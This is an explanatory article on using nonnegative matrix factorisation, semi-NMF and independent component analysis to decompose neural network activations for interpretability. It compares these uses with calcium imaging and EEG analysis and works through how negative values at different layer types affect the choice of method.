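# Nonnegative matrix factorisation and independent component analysis of neural network activations

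## Activations as recordings: what NMF and ICA do and where they come from

Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) and independent component analysis (ICA) are statistical methods for splitting a large table of measurements into a small number of patterns that recur in it. Neuroscientists use NMF to separate cells that overlap in a microscope film, and ICA to separate eye blinks from brain activity in scalp recordings. Researchers have also applied both methods to artificial neural networks, using a table of each unit's activation on each input for a given layer. They hope that a person can make sense of a few dozen patterns across units, since thousands of separate units are too many to examine.

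This work is part of interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Researchers have been applying ordinary data analysis to the internal states of networks for a fairly long time. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount that in 1991 Elman applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the hidden states of a simple recurrent network and followed how those states moved as the network processed a sentence word by word.

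### From a network to a matrix

A neural network is a series of steps, called layers, that each turn one list of numbers into another. Each position in a list is a unit, or neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. A typical unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights, so nobody decides in advance what a unit will respond to.

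Many image models apply the same detectors at every position in a picture. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which works with the image classifier GoogLeNet, treats the activations of one layer as a cube whose first two axes give the position in the picture and whose third gives the channel, or detector. Flattening the cube gives a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position, so a layer with 500 channels over a 14 by 14 grid yields 500 rows and 196 columns for a single picture. An analyst can factorise the matrix from one picture, as *Building Blocks* does, or set the columns from many pictures side by side in a larger matrix and factorise that.

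In a language model the columns are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Current language models are mostly transformers, and a transformer keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens. Feed-forward layers, usually called MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron"), work on each token separately. In its simplest form an MLP layer takes the residual-stream vector $x$ and computes

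$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{out}}\,h,$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The entries of $h$, which is usually several times longer than $x$, are the MLP activations. To build the matrix, the analyst picks a layer, runs text through the model, saves either $h$ or $x$ at every token and writes the saved vectors next to each other. A thousand passages of 200 tokens give 200,000 columns.

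In both cases the result is an activation matrix $A$ with units as rows and observations as columns, and the aim is to approximate it as

$$A \approx ZY.$$

Each of the $k$ columns of $Z$ is a component, which is a pattern across units. Every observation is a weighted sum of these $k$ patterns, and the corresponding column of $Y$ lists the weights.

### Why not read the neurons one at a time?

Studying neurons one at a time sometimes works. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers who inspected individual neurons in recurrent language networks found some that tracked quotation marks, line lengths and brackets. *Building Blocks* uses GoogLeNet because its neurons seem unusually meaningful; several respond to floppy ears, each to a slightly different droop. But even in GoogLeNet, a layer has tens of thousands of neurons if each position is counted separately, and many of their activations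 rise and fall together, so studying each neuron alone is wasteful.

The worse problem is polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Someone who looks only at its strongest responses may notice only the cats. Even a label that covers both explains little.

A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer of two units has to store three features, and training assigns them the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, each at 120 degrees to the others. When only the first feature is present, the activation vector is $(1, 0)$, and its dot products with the three directions are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. A later layer that discards the negative values recovers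 the first feature alone. When all three features are present, their vectors sum to zero and the information is lost, so the arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together. The first unit's activation changes with all three features, so the unit looks polysemantic when examined alone.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about real networks, and Barez and colleagues list it as one. Units can be polysemantic without it. A network could store three features in three dimensions along directions that are not aligned with its units, and each unit would still respond to several features. A factorisation with few components has the best chance of finding the features in this case, because there are no more features than units.

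### The factorisations

If $A \approx ZY$ with a small error, infinitely many other factorisations fit equally well, because $ZM$ and $M^{-1}Y$ have the same product as $Z$ and $Y$ for any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $M$. *Review on data analysis methods for mesoscale neural imaging in vivo* organises the analysis methods of brain imaging around this problem. Least squares alone leads to PCA, whose components may each contain signal from several cells, and the other methods add assumptions that narrow the choice. The resulting factorisation depends mostly on these assumptions, and a large part of what follows is about whether they suit neural networks.

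NMF assumes that nothing is negative:

$$\min_{Z,\,Y}\ \lVert A - ZY \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to } Z \ge 0,\ Y \ge 0,$$

where the norm is the sum of squared errors over all entries. Suppose there are three units and two components, $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 3)$. An observation with coefficients 2 and 1 is $(4, 3, 3)$. The middle unit belongs to both components and its value of 3 is the sum of their shares. Because no component can cancel part of another, whatever a component contains has to be there in every observation that uses it, and this pushes the solution towards parts. The constraint also costs accuracy: for the same $k$, PCA fits at least as well. According to *Building Blocks*, groups from NMF seem more independent and more meaningful than groups without the constraint, but that is the experience of people who used them and not a measurement.

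Semi-NMF drops the constraint on the components and keeps it on the coefficients:

$$\min_{Z,\,Y}\ \lVert A - ZY \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to } Y \ge 0.$$

$A$ can now contain negative numbers, so a component can raise some units' activations and lower others', but the amount of a component in an observation still cannot be negative. *Localized semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (LocaNMF) of widefield calcium imaging data* (Saxena, Kinsella and colleagues, 2020) applies a related semi-nonnegative factorisation to films of brain activity.

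ICA leaves all signs free and makes an assumption about statistics instead. In the definition that Makeig, Jung and colleagues (1996), in *Independent Component Analysis of Electroencephalographic Data*, give, the task is to find a matrix $W$ and a vector $w$ such that the entries of $u = Wx + w$ are statistically independent, where $x$ is one observation. Independence means that the joint probability density is the product of the separate ones,

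$$f(u) = \prod_i f_i(u_i).$$

PCA guarantees only that the entries are uncorrelated, which is much weaker than independence because two quantities can have zero correlation and still be large at the same time. In the notation above, the columns of $W^{-1}$ are the components $Z$, and the entries of $u$, here called scores, make up $Y$.

In practice, ICA looks for independent components by looking for non-Gaussian scores. The analyst first whitens the data, centring and rescaling them so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, which leaves only a rotation to choose. If the data were Gaussian, the whitened data would have the same distribution in every direction, and no rotation would be better than another. Real sources are often far from Gaussian, near zero most of the time and occasionally large. Excess kurtosis measures this, and is zero for a Gaussian and high for such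 heavy-tailed quantities. Mixing lowers it. Two independent sources of equal variance, each with an excess kurtosis of 6, give a mixture in equal parts with an excess kurtosis of 3. The rotation with the heaviest tails is therefore a good candidate for the one that undoes the mixing. ICA cannot determine the order, scale or sign of the components. In its standard form, which *PWC-ICA* writes out for brain recordings, it also assumes no more sources than sensors.

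A sparse autoencoder (SAE), currently the better-known tool for this job, is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, give an objective that in the present letters reads

$$\min_{Z,\,Y}\ \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert a_t - Z y_t \rVert^2 + \lambda R(y_t), \qquad y_t = f(a_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is a column of $A$, the penalty $R$ (typically the sum of absolute values) keeps most coefficients at zero, and $f$ is the encoder, usually a single hidden layer. SAE dictionaries are typically overcomplete, with more components than the activation space has dimensions, so an SAE at least has room for features in superposition. SAEs also come from neuroscience, as a version of sparse coding, which computational neuroscientists designed to understand representations in biological brains.

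### Cells in a film

The two recordings from neuroscience fit the same notation as the two kinds of model:

| Recording | Row of $A$ | Column of $A$ | Column of $Z$ | Row of $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium film | pixel | frame | footprint of a cell | brightness of that cell over time |
| EEG | electrode | moment | scalp map of a source | activity of that source over time |
| Image model | channel | position in a picture | pattern across channels | heat map over the picture |
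| Language model | unit | token | pattern across units | strength at each token |

When a neuron fires, calcium rises inside it and makes a fluorescent indicator in the cell glow more brightly. Calcium imaging uses a microscope to film this glow in hundreds of cells at once. The film flattens a volume of tissue onto a plane, so cells at different depths can share pixels. The traditional method was to outline each cell by hand and average the pixels inside the outline, which mixes in light from overlapping neighbours.

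Mukamel, Nimmerjahn and Schnitzer (2009), in *Automated analysis of cellular signals from large-scale calcium imaging data*, automated the sorting with ICA. Kwan (2010), in *Toward reconstructing spike trains from large-scale calcium imaging data*, describes their steps. PCA first reduces the film to its directions of largest variance, because ICA is prone to error with many detectors and an unknown number of sources. ICA then searches for components that are sparse in space and time. Finally, a segmentation step splits components that cover several separate regions, since ICA can combine cells whose activity is correlated. The procedure recovered the activity of more than 100 cells from single recordings of the cerebellum in awake mice. Simultaneous electrode recordings from two types of cell confirmed that the extracted signals followed the real spikes.

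Kwan also tried the software on mouse visual cortex, where it found about 90 per cent of the active cells but missed some that were dim or very rarely active. The set of cells it returned varied slightly with the number of principal components. In spinal cord, where the neurons fired so often that their activity was probably not sparse in time, it found only a subset of them.

Overlap is the harder problem. Pnevmatikakis, Soudry and colleagues (2016), in *Simultaneous Denoising, Deconvolution, and Demixing of Calcium Imaging Data*, model the film as

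$$A = ZY + bf^{\top} + E,$$

where $Z$ holds the footprints, $Y$ the calcium traces, $bf^{\top}$ a background that varies over time and $E$ the noise. Their method, constrained NMF, requires footprints and traces to be nonnegative and adds what is known about cells and microscopes. Footprints must be sparse. Traces must follow the rise and slow decay of the indicator when the frame rate allows it, and the leftover error at each pixel must match a noise level estimated in advance. The algorithm improves the footprints with the traces held fixed, then the traces with the footprints held fixed. After each round it merges components that overlap and are correlated in time, and removes those that contribute almost nothing.

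On a simulated pair of heavily overlapping cells, PCA followed by ICA tended to assign each shared pixel to one cell or neither, and the two traces leaked into each other. No linear filter could make the outputs independent, so ICA's assumption of independence did not hold. Plain NMF handled the overlap better but returned noisy traces, and in a simulation with ten cells it sometimes joined cells that did not touch. Constrained NMF recovered the footprints accurately, with almost no leakage. In a film of mouse visual cortex, the analysis started with 300 components and lost 31 through merging or removal. One neuron had initially been split into three components.

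Much of the advantage over plain NMF came from knowledge about cells (their compact shape, their size and the chemistry of the indicator), so the result is not a recommendation of NMF for networks. The units of an MLP layer have no such layout, and nothing like an indicator curve governs their activations. The closest case in the paper is probably the one with dendrites, the long branches of neurons, which stretch across the picture and overlap heavily. Pnevmatikakis and colleagues therefore dropped the constraints on location and timing, kept sparsity and started from 50 random components. They obtained separated components that resembled the dendritic structures visible in the film. They also write that no measure of performance for such methods is universally accepted.

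### Blinks and rhythms on the scalp

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the head. Tissue and skull spread the electrical activity from each source widely and with effectively no delay, so every electrode records roughly a weighted sum of the sources at that moment, as ICA assumes.

Makeig and colleagues reported a first application of ICA to EEG, using recordings from volunteers who listened for faint noises with their eyes closed, in a warm, dim room meant to make them drowsy. ICA turned 14 channels, thirteen from the scalp and one for eye movements, into 14 traces. One trace held most of a theta wave (near 7 Hz) that had been spread across many electrodes. Another contained bursts of alpha activity (near 10 Hz) that were not obvious in the raw data. A third isolated slow eye movements, a fourth held most of the 60 Hz interference from the power line, and two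 looked like muscle activity. Six more contained short bursts that the researchers found hard to characterise, so the separation was only partly successful.

They then trained ICA twice on the same data with different random starting weights, data orders and learning rates. When they matched the outputs on a fresh segment, 11 of the 14 pairs correlated above 0.95 and none below 0.894. The solution was therefore not an accident of the starting point, though it could still be wrong. It did depend on the subject's state. Weights trained on the alert part of a session gave outputs that became more correlated with each other when the subject grew drowsy, and less correlated when the subject woke up. Something similar would probably happen if you fitted ICA to a language model's activations on one kind of text and applied it to another.

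Jung, Makeig and colleagues (2000), in *Removing electroencephalographic artifacts by blind source separation*, used ICA to clean recordings. The analyst computes the scores, sets the rows that belong to artefacts to zero and multiplies back by $W^{-1}$ to get a recording without them. To decide which rows to delete, the analyst uses both the component's map on the scalp and its time course. According to SCCN's *EEG artifact removal using Blind Source Separation*, blinks should project to the front of the head and show large, isolated peaks. Such peaks give the scores a heavy-tailed distribution, and *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior* gives this as the reason that ICA is especially good at finding blinks. Jung and colleagues tested the method on data from normal and autistic subjects and found that it compared favourably with regression and PCA.

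### How far the analogy holds

The constraints of NMF hold for a calcium film because neither light nor the area of a cell can be negative. ReLU activations are also nonnegative, but this guarantees only that $A$ is nonnegative. NMF makes the extra assumption that the patterns behind the activations combine without cancelling. Many layers of language models also contain negative values, which affects the choice of method.

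The linear mixing in an EEG likewise has a physical cause. A residual stream is a sum, since each layer adds its output to it, but a sum of layer outputs need not be a sum of concepts with fixed directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts do have such directions. Linear mixing is harder to justify for MLP activations, because they have passed through a nonlinear function $\sigma$. Even if the inputs to $\sigma$ were perfect linear mixtures, its outputs generally would not be.

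The number of sources is uncertain for both electrode recordings and network activations. Makeig and colleagues called it questionable to assume exactly as many sources as electrodes. If superposition is common in language models, the mismatch between the number of sources and the number of activation dimensions could be far larger, and ordinary ICA would have to return components that mix several sources.

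These methods mostly ignore order in time. Shuffling the columns of $A$ does not change the objectives of NMF and semi-NMF, and Makeig and colleagues deliberately shuffled their time points. But tokens in a text are far from independent. Lubana and colleagues measured two language models and found that up to about 80 per cent of the variance in a token's activations lay in directions already present in at most 100 preceding tokens. They criticise SAEs for treating the features at each token as independent of those at the previous one, but the criticism also applies to a plain factorisation. Because of this dependence, 200,000 tokens provide much less evidence than 200,000 independent observations would.

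The most serious difference between the two uses of NMF is that a cell in a recording exists whether or not NMF finds it, while a component of a network's activations may not exist apart from the factorisation. I think this difference is also the easiest to miss, because the mathematics is the same in both cases and no formula shows it.

An electrode in the tissue can confirm that a component found in a brain recording is real, as happened with the mouse cerebellum. Language models have no second instrument of that kind, and a component with a tidy pattern and an obvious label may still be a product of the method's constraints.

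However, a network is a far better subject for experiments than a brain. An analyst can record every unit without measurement noise, run the same input again and get the same activations up to rounding, and collect as many observations as the available compute allows. Interventions are also exact. When Jung and colleagues deleted a blink from an EEG, they changed only the recording, but deleting a component from a layer during a computation (ablation) or adding one (steering) changes what the network computes afterwards. The analyst can then compare the output with and without the component.

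## Choosing a layer and a method that suits its signs

Even an analyst who can record every unit has to decide where in the network to record. That decision narrows the choice of method, because some sites produce no negative values and others produce large values of both signs.

### Which signs occur where

An image model's convolutional layers, which apply the same detectors at every position, are the easiest case. After a ReLU, all their values are zero or positive, and many are exactly zero. The thesis *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2019) measures a layer's complexity by the smallest $k$ that allows an exact NMF of its activations. Such a factorisation exists only if the activations are nonnegative. Before the ReLU, the same layer has values of both signs, so it helps to check the smallest entry of $A$ before fitting.

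GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, uses a smoother relative of ReLU called GELU in its MLP layers:

$$\text{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $x$. Its lowest value is about $-0.17$, near $x = -0.75$, and strongly negative inputs give almost zero. Each negative value is small, but there can be a lot of them. An MLP layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons, and if all of them sat at the minimum, their activation vector would have length $0.17 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 9.4$, the same as a single neuron firing at 9.4. Real layers should fall well short of that. The analyst can measure the problem by dividing the sum of the squared negative entries of $A$ by the sum of all squared entries.

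Most recent language models have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream. In SwiGLU, the version that *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) describes as common in model families such as PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen, the activation of a neuron is

$$h = \text{Swish}(g)\cdot u, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x,\quad u = w_{\text{in}}\cdot x, \qquad \text{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

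Swish looks much like GELU, but it is multiplied by $u$, which can be any number. With $g = 3$, the activation is about 11.4 when $u = 4$ and about $-11.4$ when $u = -4$. The activation can also be weakly negative when $g$ is slightly below zero, because Swish is then slightly negative and a positive $u$ gives a negative product. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe both cases and warn against treating Swish as ReLU, because they found neurons for which the small negative values clearly mattered. All 12 models they studied, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, have gated neurons.

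The residual stream also has both positive and negative values, because it is a sum of layer outputs, which can have either sign. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, list three kinds of extreme value that earlier work had found in it: dimensions that are systematically far larger than the rest, rare "massive" activations, and tokens that receive attention from many others and tend to have unusually long vectors. These can distort the results of methods that minimise squared error. A token whose vector is 100 times longer than usual can contribute 10,000 times as much to the error, so the first components may describe a handful of odd tokens. Liu and Han reduce the problem by scaling every token's vector to length one before fitting ICA.

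Depth matters too, though less for the choice of method. Liu and Han found that ICA components in shallow layers mostly depend on the current token, while those in deeper layers depend on more of the preceding text. Layers near the input are therefore probably a better place to start when studying spelling, and deeper layers when studying topics.

### Why nonnegativity favours parts

There is no physical reason for the factors of network activations to be nonnegative, as there is for those of a calcium imaging film. The case for nonnegative factors rests on the intuition, which Hoyer (2004) describes in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, that parts add up to a whole and are not subtracted from it.

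A small example shows how the nonnegativity constraint produces parts when the data contain them. Suppose one unit responds to eyes and another to mouths, and three pictures give the activations $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. PCA without centring returns the directions $(1, 1)$, a whole face, and $(1, -1)$, eyes minus mouth. It describes the eye-only picture as half of each, and the mouth values cancel. NMF has no negative values to cancel with, so an exact description of that picture cannot use any component that includes the mouth. Likewise, an exact description of the mouth-only picture cannot use any component that includes eyes. The only exact solution with two components is therefore $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, apart from their order and scale.

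NMF therefore relies mostly on zeros in the data to separate the parts. If every unit were always well above zero, many blends of eye and mouth would fit equally well, and nonnegativity would not favour the separate parts. On real data, NMF can fail to find parts for other reasons too. Hoyer reran NMF on two sets of face photographs. One gave the familiar mouths, noses and eyes, but the other, in which the faces were less carefully aligned, gave patterns that covered the whole face. He got parts from the second set only after requiring each component to be sparse, with most of its entries at or near zero.

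Even where activations are nonnegative, their effects on the rest of the network can cancel. Two neurons with opposite output weights can both fire at 3 and together add nothing to the residual stream. NMF can still group them in one component, which would look strong but have no effect. Opposing weights are common in at least gated models: Gerstner and Schütze found that later layers tend towards neurons that write roughly the opposite of the direction they detect. A component that looks additive in $A$ therefore still needs to be tested for its effect on the output.

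### Dependence on the axes

Nonnegativity and sparsity describe the values of individual units, so they are meaningful only if the individual units are. Rotating the three pictures above by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$, $(-0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0, 1.41)$. The rotation preserves the distances and angles between them, but NMF no longer applies because one entry is negative.

NMF's results depend on the choice of axes, and whether this matters depends on the site. An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the network computes. This gives the analyst some reason to look for patterns in terms of individual neurons. The residual stream has no such function acting on its separate dimensions. If you rotate every vector in the stream, and rotate all the weights that read from it and write to it to match, the network gives the same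 outputs. (Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each layer reads it, complicates this a little. In models where it only adjusts the vector's length and then multiplies each dimension by a fixed factor, those factors can be merged into the next weights, and the rotation still leaves the outputs unchanged.) NMF of the rotated stream would nonetheless give different components or fail outright, which is a drawback in a method meant to describe the network.

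The outlier dimensions are some evidence against the claim that these axes are arbitrary. They stand out along particular axes, so training evidently does not affect all directions equally. But a few unusually large dimensions are hardly evidence that the other dimensions carry parts that add up, so they do not justify using NMF here.

Plain semi-NMF does not have the problem. For any rotation $Q$,

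$$\lVert QA - (QZ)Y \rVert_F = \lVert A - ZY \rVert_F,$$

and the only constraint is on $Y$, which has not changed. The best components of the rotated data are simply the old components rotated. ICA is even less sensitive: with all dimensions kept, whitening undoes any invertible linear change of coordinates, so the scores remain the same up to order, scale and sign. Semi-NMF lacks this wider freedom, since stretching one unit gives its errors more weight.

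Enforcing sparsity makes the factorisation depend on the coordinate axes again. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies semi-NMF to MLP activations, because these often contain both signs, and keeps only the largest few per cent of the entries in each component. If the rule keeps one entry of two, the component $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$, but the same component in rotated coordinates could be $(5, 0)$, which loses nothing. This dependence is useful for MLP neurons because the result is a short list of neurons, but in a residual stream the list would consist of arbitrary coordinates.

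The sign of a gated neuron's activation is also arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because its activation changes sign on every token and its output weights change sign to compensate. Whether the neuron is positive or negative on tokens about football, for example, is therefore an accident of training. Any method that treats positive and negative values differently will give different answers for two networks that compute the same function.

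### Workarounds for signed data

Barez and colleagues call classical NMF unsuitable for neural network activations because these can be negative and the necessary preprocessing may distort their structure. This seems right for most sites in current language models, but it is too strong as a general claim because it overlooks ReLU layers, whose outputs are never negative. The amount of distortion depends on the preprocessing used.

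Suppose a concept lies on the axis $(1, -1)$ in a space of two units. One input is at one end, $(1, -1)$, another is at the opposite end, $(-1, 1)$, and a third lacks the concept altogether and sits at $(0, 0)$. The treatments give the following results, with the scale of each component chosen for convenience:

| Treatment | Data after treatment | Components | Coefficients of the three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
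| Clip, then NMF | $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0,0)$ | $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ | $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0,0)$ |
| Add 1, then NMF | $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(1,1)$ | $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ | $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ |
| Split, then NMF | $(1,0,0,1)$, $(0,1,1,0)$, $(0,0,0,0)$ | $(1,0,0,1)$, $(0,1,1,0)$ | $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0,0)$ |
| Semi-NMF | unchanged | $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ | $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0,0)$ |
| ICA | unchanged | $(1,-1)$ | $1$, $-1$, $0$ |

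**Adding a constant** does the most obvious damage. The input without the concept now looks like an equal mixture of both ends, so someone who reads the coefficients would conclude that it contains a moderate amount of each. With only one component, the concept is lost entirely, because the best single component of the shifted data is $(1, 1)$, the constant the analyst added, and all three inputs get a coefficient of 1. The shift also removes most of the zeros, which make NMF favour parts.

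Green and Bailey (2023), in *Algorithms for Non-Negative Matrix Factorization on Noisy Data With Negative Values*, make the general point that fitting shifted data is a different problem from fitting the original. Their own remedy, Shift-NMF, adds the same constant $c$ to the reconstruction:

$$\lVert (A + c) - (ZY + c) \rVert_F^2 = \lVert A - ZY \rVert_F^2.$$

The constant cancels, and the method fits the original data with nonnegative factors. This suits the telescope data it is intended for, where the true signal is never negative and values below zero are noise. It would not help with a gated neuron at $-11.4$, because that value is part of the computation and the closest a nonnegative $ZY$ can come to it is zero.

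In the table, **clipping** keeps the two ends of the axis distinct only because each has a positive entry. If the concept lay on the axis $(1, 1)$ instead, the input $(-1, -1)$ would become $(0, 0)$, the same as the input without the concept. Clipping also turns fluctuation around zero into a positive average. Green and Bailey simulated 500 noisy spectra, each with two peaks, set the negative values to zero and fitted two components. Both components had a positive offset in regions where the true signal was zero. Activations have no measurement noise, but a unit that fluctuates around zero for reasons unrelated to any component would have the same effect. The sign of a gated neuron is arbitrary, yet it changes what clipping removes. A neuron with activations 3 and $-2$ on two tokens becomes $(3, 0)$, while an equivalent neuron with reversed signs becomes $(0, 2)$. Taking absolute values,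 which some software offers instead, avoids this asymmetry but makes the two ends of the axis identical.

**Splitting** each unit into a positive and a negative part doubles the number of rows but loses no information. The arbitrary signs of gated neurons don't matter, since reversing a neuron's sign only swaps two rows. However, nonnegativity alone may not be enough to find the structure in split data. Hoyer filtered photographs of natural scenes and split the contrast into ON and OFF channels, roughly as the retina does. Plain NMF found only round blobs. When he required the coefficients to be highly sparse, it found edges and lines at various orientations, as one would expect from the early visual system.

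Splitting each unit into a positive row and a negative row works best when components seldom change the same unit in opposite directions. If one component raises a unit by 3 and another lowers it by 2, the recorded value is 1, which splitting stores as 1 in the positive row and 0 in the negative row. NMF fits the two rows separately, so it cannot reproduce the value as 3 minus 2.

**Semi-NMF** allows such cancellation between components and needs no change to the data. In the example it needs two components for one axis. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, prove that an exact semi-NMF needs either as many components as the rank of the matrix (the number of independent directions in it) or one more. The smaller number suffices only if some vector $z$ has a positive dot product with every nonzero column, so that all of them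 lie strictly on one side of a plane through the origin. In the example, no vector has a positive dot product with both $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The condition involves only dot products, so it does not depend on the choice of axes.

The theorem also shows how little the constraint on the coefficients restricts the fit. For example, two independent concepts might each have two ends, at $(\pm 1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 1)$. A reader would want four components, one for each end, but three are enough for an exact fit: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The input $(-1, 0)$ is then the sum of the second and third components, although it has nothing to do with the second concept. A low error therefore does not show that the components are the right ones.

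Semi-NMF can have the same problem that the added constant caused if all activations share a large average. Suppose a third unit is always at 5, so that the inputs are $(1, -1, 5)$, $(-1, 1, 5)$ and $(0, 0, 5)$. Two components, one for each end, now fit the data exactly, and the input without the concept is again half of each. Subtracting each unit's average beforehand removes the problem here. This is possible with semi-NMF because, unlike NMF, it accepts negative data.

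**ICA** centres the data anyway and needs only one component, with a score of 1 at one end, $-1$ at the other and 0 in the middle. If the ends are rare and equally common, the score is strongly non-Gaussian, which ICA requires. For example, the excess kurtosis is 97 when 1 per cent of tokens are split equally between the two ends and the rest are at zero. One signed component is the better description if the ends are true opposites, such as singular and plural. It is misleading if they are unrelated concepts that point in opposite directions, and an analyst who looks only at the highest scores will miss one of them. Liu and Han inspect both sides of a component where necessary. Semi-NMF gives each end its own component, but nothing in its output shows that the two belong to the same axis.

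### What Ecco does with negative values

Ecco, a software library for examining transformer language models, has an NMF tool that makes it easy to try a factorisation. The source code on Ecco's *NMF* documentation page shows that the tool replaces negative values with zero. According to a comment in the code, GPT-2's GELU allows small negative values. The tool then runs a standard NMF routine with a fixed random seed and, by default, ten components.

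Clipping is a reasonable shortcut for GPT-2, because it changes no entry by more than 0.17. But the code clips regardless of the activation function, so on gated activations it would set even strongly negative values to zero without a warning. According to Green and Bailey, the NMF routine in the Python library scikit-learn stops with an error when it meets a negative entry. That is safer, but clipping the data first prevents the error.

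By default, Ecco stacks the neurons of all the recorded layers into one matrix, so a component can span several layers, and layers with larger activations have more influence on the fit. The documentation's example reduces the more than 18,000 neurons of DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, to 32 components. The code stores the strength of each pattern at each token under the name `components`; these are the coefficients $Y$ in the notation used here, not the columns of $Z$.

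### Methods by recording site

| Recording site | Signs | Suitable methods | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer after ReLU | never negative | NMF | blended parts, especially if the data contain few zeros |
| MLP neurons after GELU | no lower than about $-0.17$ | NMF after clipping, or semi-NMF | many small negative values that add up |
| Gated MLP neurons | large values of both signs | semi-NMF, with or without sparse components; ICA with more caution | clipping that deletes one side of each neuron according to an arbitrary sign |
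| Residual stream | both signs, with outliers | ICA or plain semi-NMF, after rescaling each token | components that describe a few extreme tokens or dimensions |

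## Factorising image-model activations with NMF

A convolutional layer's activations are nonnegative after a ReLU, so NMF works on them without any change to the data. Researchers have used it this way since at least 2018, at first to condense a layer's activations enough for people to interpret and later to explain why a classifier chose a particular class.

### From a layer to heat maps

The analyst saves the chosen layer's output after the ReLU and flattens it into $A$, with one column per position. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) puts the positions of several pictures into one matrix. The pictures can differ in size, because NMF doesn't use the order of the columns or which picture each one comes from.

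The analyst then chooses $k$ and fills $Z$ and $Y$ with positive starting values, often random ones. To fit the two matrices, Collins and colleagues use multiplicative updates, an algorithm that Lee and Seung described in 2001. It alternates between

$$Y \leftarrow Y \odot \frac{Z^{\top}A}{Z^{\top}ZY} \qquad\text{and}\qquad Z \leftarrow Z \odot \frac{AY^{\top}}{ZYY^{\top}},$$

where $\odot$ and the fraction bars work entry by entry. In the first formula, $Z^{\top}A$ measures how well each component matches the data at each position, and $Z^{\top}ZY$ measures how well it matches the current reconstruction $ZY$. If the reconstruction contains too little of a component, the ratio is above 1 and the coefficient grows. If it contains too much, the coefficient shrinks. The second formula does the same for the entries of $Z$. No entry can become negative, because every number in the formulas is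 zero or positive. Neither update can increase the squared error, so the analyst repeats them until the error has almost stopped falling.

Multiplicative updates cannot change an entry that is exactly zero, so the starting values matter. NNDSVD (nonnegative double singular value decomposition), a common alternative to random starting values, derives them from the data's directions of greatest variation and often produces zeros. The analyst should replace those zeros with small positive numbers before running multiplicative updates.

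Suppose a layer has three channels and a tiny picture has four positions, with activations $(2,0,1)$, $(4,0,2)$, $(0,3,0)$ and $(2,3,1)$. Two components, $(2,0,1)$ and $(0,3,0)$, rebuild them exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&4&0&2\\ 0&0&3&3\\ 1&2&0&1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0\\ 0&3\\ 1&0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1&2&0&1\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With these components fixed and every coefficient starting at 1, the entries of $Z^{\top}A$ at the second position are 10 and 0, and those of $Z^{\top}ZY$ are 5 and 9. The update changes the coefficients to $1 \times 10/5 = 2$ and $1 \times 0/9 = 0$, which are already correct. One update is enough only because the components are known and share no channels, whereas a real fit takes many rounds.

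Each row of $Y$ folds back into a heat map. If the four positions fill a two-by-two grid row by row, the maps of the two components are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&2\\ 0&1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0&0\\ 1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first component is strongest at the top right, half as strong at the top left and bottom right, and absent at the bottom left. Both components are present at the bottom right. Real maps are coarse because deep layers have few positions. Collins and colleagues interpolate them to the size of the picture.

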